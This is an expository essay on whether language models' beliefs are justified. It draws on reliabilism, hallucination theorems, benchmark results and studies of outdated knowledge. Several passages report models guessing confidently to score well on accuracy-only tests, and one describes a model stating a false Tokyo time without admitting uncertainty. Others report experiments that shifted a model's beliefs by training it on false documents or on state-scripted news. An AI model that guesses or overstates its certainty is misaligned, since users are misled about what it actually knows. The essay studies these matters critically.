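A weighted vote fails when the writers with the most weight are wrong, or when one writer is in effect counted many times. Popular misconceptions are the simplest case. Joshi and colleagues took their main questions from TruthfulQA, a test on which larger models were generally found to be less truthful in 2021. A 2022 follow-up study found that the trend reversed in still larger models. One explanation is that a model first gets better at predicting what most people write, and later learns to tell which writers avoid the common error. The model can learn this only if somebody has corrected the misconception in print.

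Governments that control the press can publish the same message in many documents and suppress most of the replies. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public training corpus for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long overlaps with such text in 3.1 million Chinese documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The proportion was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a model that had learned to distrust such sites would have missed most of this material.

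Waight and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 2 further on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy". In a comparison across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, commercial models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That comparison shows only a correlation, and a favourable tone is not the same as a false belief, but the training experiment shows that state-controlled news can change a model's answers.

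The risk is greater in languages with less text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) justifies removing Russian state propaganda from a multilingual model's training data partly by citing Russia's censorship laws. On some topics, these laws punish anyone who disagrees with the state, so one side is missing from Russian text and the remaining agreement doesn't reflect the independent judgments that Condorcet's theorem assumes.

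Models repeat propaganda much less often when other sources cover the subject. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier, smaller studies suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that, on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. These models were searching the web, so the result is not direct evidence about training, but it is what the weighted-vote picture would predict when only one side has written about a subject.

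Text written by language models adds a less visible kind of copying. A thousand machine-written articles may use different words and appear under different names, but if one model wrote them all, they are not independent reports. Suppose 60% of the human-written pages on a question give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one. A model that learns those proportions and always gives the most likely answer will be wrong every time. If pages written by that model make up 9% of the next corpus, the share estimated for recent US news articles, the wrong answer's share rises from 60% to about 64%. If they make up half, it rises to 80%. In Krestnikov's experiments, models preferred a consistent falsehood in 72% of comparisons when its share was 60%, and in 90% when its share was 80%.

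If the right answer had started with 60%, the same process would have strengthened it. Either way, the new corpus would show more agreement than the human writers ever had, and a model trained on it would have little way to detect this. Historical-text models avoid this problem if their corpora end at the intended cutoff, because there were no machine-written articles in 1931.

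## Whether learning from text is a reliable way to form beliefs

A model that weighs its sources well could have mostly true beliefs without having checked any of them. Process reliabilists think this might be enough to justify those beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) noted that wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and guesswork often lead to errors and don't seem to justify beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning do seem to justify them, and mostly produce true ones. He concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that caused it is. A reliable process can still make some mistakes, so a justified belief can be false. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, or be able to defend the belief.

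### Reliable if the inputs are true

Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, and a good memory preserves mistakes as well as truths. Goldman calls reasoning and memory *belief-dependent* because some of their inputs are beliefs. He therefore asks less of them than of *belief-independent* processes such as seeing, which have no beliefs among their inputs. A belief-dependent process only has to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true.

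On the basic theory, a belief is justified if and only if it comes directly from either a reliable belief-independent process or a belief-dependent process that is at least conditionally reliable and starts from justified beliefs. De Saussure's belief about where the mercury stood came from looking at it, but any conclusion he drew about the effect of altitude also depended on what he already believed about boiling at lower heights.

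The reliability of learning from text, like that of memory and reasoning, depends largely on whether the inputs are true. Suppose that 90% of the claims a model learns from are true, and that it reproduces 95% of them correctly. About 86% of its resulting beliefs will be true, and perfect reproduction would raise that only to 90%. Giving more weight to better sources can raise the figure further, but it won't remove an error that nothing in the corpus contradicts.

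Pretraining does not fit Goldman's definitions exactly. Its inputs are sentences, not beliefs of the model, and Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only events inside the believer as part of the process. Strictly, then, pretraining is belief-independent and has to be reliable outright, given the text the model actually receives. One could instead treat the writers and the model as a single process, with the writers' beliefs as inputs. Reynolds warns against drawing the boundary so widely, because every chatbot would then get credit for the resources of human science. On either reading, the model needs a mostly true corpus. The choice between these readings matters only in unusual cases, such as a corpus of true claims that the writers had no good reason to believe.

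### Which process produced the answer

Metabstract's *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* gives the example of Alice, who mentions at dinner that Rome is the capital of Italy. Hardly anyone would deny that her belief is justified. If a model gives the same answer, a reliabilist has to identify the process that produced it before asking how reliable that process is, and the process can be described in many ways.

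| Description of the process | What else it covers | How often the result is true |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Novels, jokes, advertisements | Often false, or not a claim at all |
| Answering geography questions | Other capitals, the heights of minor hills | Often true, but it depends on the place |
| Repeating a claim that appears thousands of times | Einstein's birthday, a few popular myths | Nearly always true |
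| Answering "Rome" when asked for Italy's capital | Nothing else | Always true |

The belief about Rome seems unjustified on the first description and justified on the last two, though the model and its answer are the same in all three. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Describing the third process as "recalling a fact stated thousands of times" would assume the belief is true, because facts are true by definition.

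The problem also arises for people. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* describes someone who sees a maple tree through a window. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more so. But the same event is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable.

Goldman had raised the problem himself and suggested that the relevant processes should be *content-neutral*, that is, defined without mentioning particular claims. He wanted to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which wouldn't justify anyone's beliefs even if the Pope were infallible. This excludes the last row of the table and perhaps the row about geography.

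James Beebe proposed a statistical test that divides a process into narrower ones until further divisions make no difference to the success rate. For a language model, the test would divide questions by how often the corpus states the answer, which greatly affects accuracy, but not by the day of the week they are asked. Critics replied that the dividing would continue until every process was either always or never right. Kampa defends a revised version in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* and notes that the generality problem may affect every major theory of justification, not only reliabilism.

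Researchers can also examine a language model's internal mechanism. Fierro and colleagues point to early work that tries to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is recalling something or guessing. If that work succeeds, it would give a good reason to group the answer "Rome" with other recalled answers rather than with guesses about geography. "Next-token prediction" is a poor description of the process on any of these approaches because it applies to everything a model writes, much as "speaking" applies to everything a person says. The most defensible description combines the mechanism with the features of the corpus that affect its success, such as how many independent sources state a claim. On that description, the same model can have justified beliefs about Rome but not about an obscure village.

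### Facts that appear once

There is also a mathematical reason why models get rare facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model which predicts text well enough will generate some falsehoods even if its corpus contains none. The result concerns *arbitrary facts*, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't apply to sums, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

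The proof assumes that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A hypothetical corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct. In 20 million of them, or 20%, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. The other 80 million repeat the birthdays of better-known people.

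If you remove a random statement of someone's birthday from the corpus, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't contain that person's birthday. The chance should be nearly the same for a new statement from the same sources, so about 20% of new statements will give birthdays that the corpus lacks. This way of estimating how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen, because people write about them that often. But it can't tell which date belongs to which person, and only one date in 365 is right, so about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the birthday statements it generates will be false. The model may well have learned the birthdays that appeared once, but their number matters because it shows how many others the corpus left out.

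Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their setting, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. For the birthdays, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. The second and third terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 0.9 and the formula would give no useful limit.

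They derived this by comparing two tasks, generating statements and sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting task, true statements are mixed with an equal number of random false ones and sorted by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain threshold. Roughly speaking, a calibrated model's error rate when it generates statements is at least twice the error rate of this sorting. No method can sort true birthdays from false ones for people the corpus never mentions, so a model that generates such birthdays will usually get them wrong.

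Pretraining, then, isn't even conditionally reliable for rare arbitrary facts, because the model will produce many false statements about them even if every statement in the corpus is true.

The theorem doesn't explain every error. Most books and articles appear many times in a large corpus, so the statistics don't force a model to invent references, but models have often done so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors can occur when a model represents the material badly. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". It receives the word as tokens, not letters. A related model got the right answer after spelling the word out.

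The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship between facts stated only once, calibration and false output, and found that the numbers varied so much between models and data sets that only the general pattern was useful. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is too large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it, although a further assumption avoids this.

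The theorem also doesn't make falsehoods inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. Post-training can make a model more like this system by teaching it to decline to answer.

### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know"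 and the tenth gave only a little.

These scores influence which methods and models developers choose. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong over three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Scoring by accuracy alone favours guesswork, which Goldman listed among the processes that don't justify beliefs.

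Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

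### How often recent models are right

In a journal version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models at their default settings on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Many of the questions are obscure, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores with and without a penalty.

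| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the total, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. So a model often has some sign that it is guessing, but a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to ignore it.

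All four models were badly overconfident. When the instructions offered 75% of the credit for declining, the models declined more often but still scored worse than if they had never answered. Post-training causes part of this overconfidence. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Figures from May 2026 show a similar pattern in newer models. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These add up to more than 100%, so the second figure must be a share of the questions the model didn't get right. That would mean it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The site gives Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about the same accuracy but much lower hallucination rates, of 36%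 and 50%. The models apparently differed less in factual recall than in how often they declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

By contrast, models rarely make mistakes about common facts such as the capitals of countries or Einstein's birthday, according to Kalai and colleagues. The same model can therefore be highly reliable on one kind of question and wrong nearly half the time on another. Its average accuracy would depend mostly on which questions the testers chose, so it wouldn't show whether a particular belief is justified.

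### Reliable without having reasons

Internalists object that reliability isn't enough even where a model has it. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. This power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but BonJour thinks it is irrational for him to believe this. In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon puts a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him, and it gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know where these beliefs come from and never checks them, and Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature.

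Truetemp is a hard case for reliabilists because he closely fits an earlier idea of theirs. David Armstrong had compared knowledge to the reading of a reliable thermometer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains. A model resembles Truetemp in that somebody else built the mechanism that makes it reliable. If it gives 87 °C as the boiling point of water in La Paz, it may have no record of where the figure came from. It is worse off than Truetemp in one respect, because his device measures the current temperature, while the model's figure depends on measurements other people made in the past.

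In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) applies the internalist argument to models. He accepts that they can pass on information reliably, but argues that they have no reflective grasp of the reasons supporting it, which people worked out beforehand. They can therefore meet a reliabilist standard of justification without having the kind he thinks knowledge requires.

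The reliabilist can reply that this standard is too high for many ordinary believers. Animals and small children don't think about where their beliefs come from, yet Goldman holds that their beliefs can be justified. He says the same about an adult who has forgotten the excellent evidence they once had for a belief. As with Ben and the stop sign, though, this case is only partly like a model's.

Goldman also amended his theory to deal with people who ignore reasons for doubt. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones goes on believing his memories, which are accurate, but Goldman denies that these beliefs are justified, because Jones could and should have used the evidence against them. The amended theory requires that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led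 her to give up the belief. In a later book, Goldman applied this to Norman, who ought to have wondered why he had seen no sign of such a power before.

This amendment gives a plausible result for language models. One process available to a model is to answer a question twice, which often shows whether it is guessing. If its two answers about someone's birthday differ, its belief in the first is unjustified even by reliabilist standards. Its belief about Rome would pass the same check. Most current models have also been trained on a good deal of text about language models' errors, which gives them some evidence about their own reliability that Norman lacked. A historical-text model would be more like Norman, because no one was writing about language models in 1931.

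A model can sometimes also give reasons for its answers. It can explain that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz because the air is thin. For Fierro and colleagues, possible forms of justification include written reasoning, citations and methods that trace an answer to training documents. But it is difficult to show that a model's answer depends on the reasons it gives. Models may also respond imperfectly to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave evidence of varying quality to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Good evidence raised their confidence, as it should. But an unrelated passage, which should have had no effect, lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%.

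So the internalist has a strong case about a birthday or an isolated figure, where a model often can't support its answer with anything else. The case is weaker for claims like the one about La Paz, which the model can connect to other things it has learned.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues' charge that chatbots produce bullshit concerns indifference to truth rather than reasons. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to hide it. VentureBeat's *Why AI is a know-it-all know-nothing* cites the charge to support its view that the process behind a model's output has nothing to do with whether the output is true.

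*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) traces the indifference to post-training. DeVilling argues that people who rate answers prefer confident, complete ones and mark down admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound as if they know. In one example, a model without access to a clock said that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, and didn't admit that it couldn't know this until the user challenged it. DeVilling attributes this to training that rewarded the impression an answer makes rather than the evidence behind it, not to any intent to mislead.

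This explains the pattern of confident errors well, but it doesn't show that models are unreliable. Reliabilists judge a process by how often it produces true beliefs. A process that doesn't aim at truth can still produce them very often when true answers are also the easiest to predict, as with capitals. A thermometer doesn't aim at truth either, yet its readings can be reliable. Truth also has some effect on training, since raters sometimes know the right answer or look it up, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions.

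The charge that models are indifferent to truth is more serious if knowledge requires the right motive. Under one of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues consider, a model knows something only if a concern for truthfulness is its sole reason for believing it. An indifferent model would know nothing by that standard, however accurate it was.

A model can be well calibrated and still mislead users by how it expresses its beliefs. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if it states every answer without hedging, a user who trusts it will believe 15 falsehoods, with nothing in the wording to suggest which answers to check.

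## Whether the beliefs would change if the facts did

A process that is usually right can still produce a belief that would have been the same whatever the facts were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Bertrand Russell's example of someone who looks at a clock at noon and correctly believes it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A text-only model receives no news after its developer finishes collecting the training text, so it may hold some true beliefs that it would still hold if the facts had since changed.

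### Sensitivity and safety

The philosopher Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text that first appeared in 1981, proposed that someone knows a claim only if it is true, she believes it, and her belief meets two further conditions:

- *Sensitivity*: if the claim were false, she would not believe it.
- *Adherence*: if the claim were true, she would believe it.

When both hold, her belief *tracks* the truth. Adherence requires more than that the claim is true and she believes it, because it also covers situations slightly different from the actual one. Nozick illustrates this with a case of Gilbert Harman's. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition but falsely deny it in later ones. One person reads only the first edition and believes the report. If she had seen a later edition, she would have changed her mind, so her belief fails adherence.

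Nozick also considered only situations in which the believer uses the same method as in the actual situation. A case that Comesaña describes in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* shows why. A grandmother sees her grandson and believes that he is well. If he were ill, his parents would hide it from her and she would still think he was well. Yet she seems to know that he is well, because she can see him. A text-only model's method is to answer from what it learned in training. If the same model searched the web, it would be using a different method.

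Most philosophers have given up sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. If you leave a glass of ice outside at noon on a July day in Tucson, you know two hours later, without looking, that the ice has melted. Yet if it had somehow stayed frozen, you would still believe that it had melted, so your belief is not sensitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an odd consequence of requiring sensitivity. George would know that he has hands, but he couldn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because such a victim would also believe that he had hands.

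Sensitivity doesn't help with arithmetic either. A model could fail the condition only by believing that 65,537 is prime in a situation where it isn't, and there is no such situation. Even a model that calls every number prime meets the condition for this belief.

Ernest Sosa proposed *safety* as a replacement for sensitivity in 1999. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have held it on the same basis and been wrong. Safety depends only on situations close to the actual one, whereas sensitivity depends on the nearest situation in which the claim is false, however far-fetched. Ice almost never survives two hours of Tucson sun, so the belief that it melted is safe. For claims like arithmetic ones, Duncan Pritchard adds that the method must not easily lead to a false belief in some other claim. The model that labels every number prime fails this test, because it would also label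 65,541 prime, and that number is divisible by 3.

Safety has problems too. Nobody has said exactly which situations count as close, and Sosa later stopped treating safety as necessary for knowledge. He imagines a joker who shows you a red surface in white light but could just as easily have shown you a white surface in red light. Your belief that the surface is red isn't safe, but Sosa thinks you probably know it. Both conditions are useful for describing how a model's beliefs depend on the facts, whether or not knowledge requires them.

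### A change of prime minister

If Vargas replaces Rojas as a country's prime minister, whether a model believes Vargas is prime minister depends on when the change happens and how many people write about it.

| Change of office | Model's likely answer | Sensitive? | Adherent? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, widely reported | Vargas (true) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before training, hardly reported, and the model misses it | Rojas (false) | No | Yes | No |
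| Before training, hardly reported, but the model learns it from one careful article | Vargas (true) | Yes | No | Yes |
| After training | Rojas (false) | No | Yes | No |

If the change is widely reported before training, the model does well on every condition. Had Vargas lost, thousands of articles would have said so, and the model would have learned that instead. A few missing articles would make no difference.

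Real models are less orderly, because they have usually read a lot about the old situation too. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced 10,035 local units, or wards, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the result. At least 20 had learned about the reform, in that they usually named the new province when the question mentioned the reorganisation. But when asked only which province an old ward is in, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a recent month and year to the question raised some models' scores to 100%.

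The plain questions named districts that no longer exist, so a model might reasonably have assumed they were about the old map. That seems to explain the answers of two Claude models, since they mostly gave the new province when the question used a ward's new name. But DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of ward names that existed both before and after the reform.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the same problem in four small models. They used 8,746 changes of office, including heads of state, heads of government and football coaches. Where a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one 4–10% of the time, most often for heads of state. Starting the question with a date reversed the preference in 61–81% of these cases. The researchers had selected cases in which a dated question already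 favoured the newer name, which makes the reversal rate less impressive. The results still show that a model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the change.

A date can also lead a model to the right answer for a poor reason. In Phan and Nguyen's study, the date made two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, about 20 percentage points less accurate on wards that had stayed in the same province, because they wrongly assigned some of those wards to a different one. These models seem to have treated the date partly as a hint that something had changed, so some of their correct answers about wards that did change province may have been guesses.

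If hardly anyone reports the change, the model will probably go on naming Rojas. If it learns of Vargas from one careful article, its belief is sensitive, since the article would not exist if Vargas had not taken office. The belief is also safe in Sosa's sense, but it fails adherence because the model would have missed the change if the developer had left out that article. The Vietnamese reform shows how much less accurate models are about changes that get less coverage. Without any hint, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the successor of all 29 provinces that had been merged into others. Even when the question mentioned the reform, they named a renamed ward's successor only 40–65% of the time. Four other models gave the correct new province for 68–84% of the wards tested but the correct new ward for at most 4%.

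If the change comes after training, the model still names Rojas and is wrong. Its belief meets adherence only because the model would hold it whatever happened. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which Llama 2, with a training cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro.

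The belief stops being sensitive before it becomes false. On the day before Rojas leaves office, the model is still right, but it would give the same answer if he had already gone. Whether the belief is safe that day depends on how secure Rojas is in office. If he faces a close election, the belief isn't safe. Beliefs about the past don't go out of date. If Rojas was prime minister in March 2025, that will always be true, which is one reason to attach dates to what a model learns.

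### The old encyclopedia

Someone who learned from an old encyclopedia that Rojas is prime minister is in much the same position. If the book is her only source, nothing that happened after it went to press can have affected her belief. But she can check the publication date and allow for the book's age. She also lives among people who will sooner or later mention that Vargas is now prime minister.

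A model's training text has no single date. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that a model's knowledge of a particular source often ends well before the cutoff its developer announces, partly because newly collected web data contains many old pages. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. Some models also give a cutoff that is too early, while making up events dated long after their real one.

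A model's confidence also doesn't show which of its beliefs are out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tested six older models on facts about who holds an office or owns a company, which may have changed since training. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, its consistency or internal signs of correctness scored 0.49–0.56 at distinguishing changed facts from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe on the models' internal activity, trained to predict change, scored 0.80–0.93 on facts it had not seen.

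The probe can't have detected the changes themselves, because no news of them had reached the models. It may have detected signs that a post was likely to change hands, such as how long someone had held it. If a system could check only a fifth of its answers, using the probe to choose them would catch 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a rule based on how often such facts change. A model may therefore contain useful information about which of its beliefs are probably out of date, but it would still need another source to learn the current facts.

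### Beliefs that depend on a few pages

The safety condition can also cover changes in what people publish. A model's true belief is *fragile* if a modest change in the published text would have given it a false one instead. This is closer to Pritchard's version of safety than to Sosa's. The date of an old battle, for example, is the same in every nearby situation, so a belief in that date could not easily have been false, even though a model could easily have believed a wrong date instead.

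Suppose that 52 of 100 pages give the right date for an event and the other 48 give the same wrong one. A model that counts the pages equally and gives the most common answer is right, but it would be wrong if three of the 52 writers had used a source with the wrong date. If 95 pages were correct, 46 of their writers would have had to make that mistake. But if those 95 writers all copied one historian, one error of hers could have made the model wrong. How fragile a belief is therefore depends on how many independent sources support it, not only on how many pages do.

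Having many sources also has a drawback, because the text that keeps a few mistaken writers from changing a true belief will also keep an outdated belief in place when only a few writers have reported a change. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the abundance of older text may be one reason models tend to use the old map of Vietnam, though they did not measure the training data. The order of training matters too. Slocum and colleagues' false documents about the vote in Kansas were a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus, but the model trained on them last and came to believe them.

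### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds explains these failures in terms of how errors get corrected. He uses "truth-tracking" to mean only a pattern of support that makes success likely in similar cases, and he doesn't use Nozick's conditions. His unit of analysis is the *arrangement*, which is a model together with any prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers used for a particular task. An arrangement's output is *answerable* to the facts if a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

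Reynolds uses *derivative answerability* to mean that a model inherits corrections people have already made. When journalists announce the wrong winner of an election and then print corrections, a model trained on their later articles benefits. *Live answerability* requires that a new mismatch between the model's beliefs and the facts can still affect its output. This can't happen in a text-only model that receives no new input.

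Reynolds sets five conditions for the arrangement to correct itself, and all of them have to hold along one connected path, so a live route is not enough. Suppose Rojas resigned this morning and an assistant has to give the right answer tonight.

1. *Access to the target*: news of the resignation has to reach the arrangement.
2. *Detectability*: the arrangement has to be able to register that the news conflicts with its answer.
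3. *An independent check*: whatever checks the answer must not simply repeat the original error. A second copy of the same model would also name Rojas.
4. *Attribution*: the conflict has to be specific enough to show what needs changing. A warning that something in a long reply is wrong may not be.
5. *Uptake*: the arrangement has to be able to change its answer for the better, and in time.

Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the warnings, the first four conditions hold but the fifth doesn't. Corrections can also be short-lived. If a user tells a model about the resignation, the model may get the answer right, but only for that conversation unless an outside memory stores the correction.

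A model can refer to a thing without meeting any of these conditions. On the accounts that make the best case for reference in a text-only model, its words or states refer because of their history, which Rojas's resignation doesn't change. The name "Rojas" still refers to him, but the model receives no news of the resignation, so it has no conflict to detect, check or act on. Reynolds illustrates this with Izzy, whose words arguably refer, and the octopus, whose messages arguably don't. Both receive only other people's words, so neither can correct an error that those words don't reveal.

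Reynolds counts the corrections a model inherits only if people made them to match the facts. A propaganda office may also revise its articles many times, and those revisions can shape a model as strongly as a scientific literature does. But if the editors were revising to suit their audience or the party line, the model inherits their skill at persuasion. This condition makes inherited correction hard to measure, because a researcher would need to know why people revised what they wrote, and the final text rarely shows that.

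### What the account predicts

Reynolds predicts that text-only models will do well where writing is plentiful, stable and a good guide to the facts. He expects them to fail more on recent events, obscure sources, local observations, new measurements, exact quantities, and what would happen if someone intervened. He also expects them to lose track of who said what and, for the same reason, to write convincing legal summaries with invented case numbers.

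He has proposed tests of these ideas but has not reported results from real systems. One test would use two sets of medical questions, the first with answers in guidelines or records and the second dependent on a current measurement of a particular patient. Searching records should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If searching records alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinctions. Another test would give one setup a frozen copy of a source and another a live connection to it, then update the source. A third would compare a checker related to the model with one trained separately. If the two were equally accurate overall, the one that repeated the model's errors less often should be more useful.

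The difference between provinces and wards in Phan and Nguyen's study fits his predictions, but it would also fit almost any theory on which models are less accurate about topics that people write about less.

That leads to the objection that the account may only restate the fact that systems do better with more relevant information. On this view, a measuring tool helps with patients because it supplies information about them, and talk of routes and conditions adds nothing. Reynolds replies that this depends on what "information" means. If it means the relevant material that reaches a system, two systems can have the same information and use it differently, as with the ignored thermometer warnings. If it means whatever information the system can use in its answer, the objection can fit any result, because anything that helped will count afterwards as more information. The objection then only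 summarises how well the system works, without explaining why or showing what to fix.

He concedes that results alone could never rule out an information account that flexible. He proposes instead that researchers fix both kinds of account in advance and compare their predictions for new combinations of tools and tasks. If a simpler information account predicts equally well, he can no longer claim that his own is useful for prediction.

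Nobody has run that comparison, but Phan and Nguyen's study offers some evidence that a model's answers depend on more than the information it is given. They gave models today's date in the general instructions that precede a conversation. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Moving the same sentence into the user's question reduced such answers by 14 to 76 percentage points for six of the eight models tested both ways. The models had the same weights and the same date in both cases, so moving the sentence changed how much the date affected their answers. This supports Reynolds's general point about uptake, though it doesn't test his other four conditions.

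## Reaching truths that no source stated

If a language model only repeated its sources, it could never do better than the best of them, and it would know only what they had said. Researchers can test both claims by building a training set that leaves out a particular truth, or by asking the model about events that haven't happened yet.

### Chess models that beat their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, written out as lists of moves. From about a billion games, they trained one model only on those between players rated no higher than 1000, and another only on those between players rated no higher than 1300. They never gave the models the rules or a picture of the board. Yet both models played at a rating of about 1500 against the chess program Stockfish.

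They played this well only at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a move with a probability of 40% comes up 40% of the time. Near 0, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose 100 weak players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly among six different blunders. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it finds the best move every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%. Like the weighted vote among documents, lowering the temperature doesn't correct shared mistakes. If all 60 players make the same blunder, the model at a temperature near 0 makes it every time.

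Zhang and colleagues proved that the low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 is only as good as the average player, so it can't beat the best one. They also found that the low temperature helped most in a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly but then lose the game with one bad move.

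A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers think its training games were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but 1500 players generally don't understand some things that 2000 players do. In the positions that came up often enough to compare, the stronger players' moves did vary less. A simpler possibility is that a network this small can't play much above 1500, whatever it learns from.

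The chess result shows that a model can be more reliable than any of its sources, but not that the model found anything new. Players rated below 1000 had probably made each of its good moves before. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

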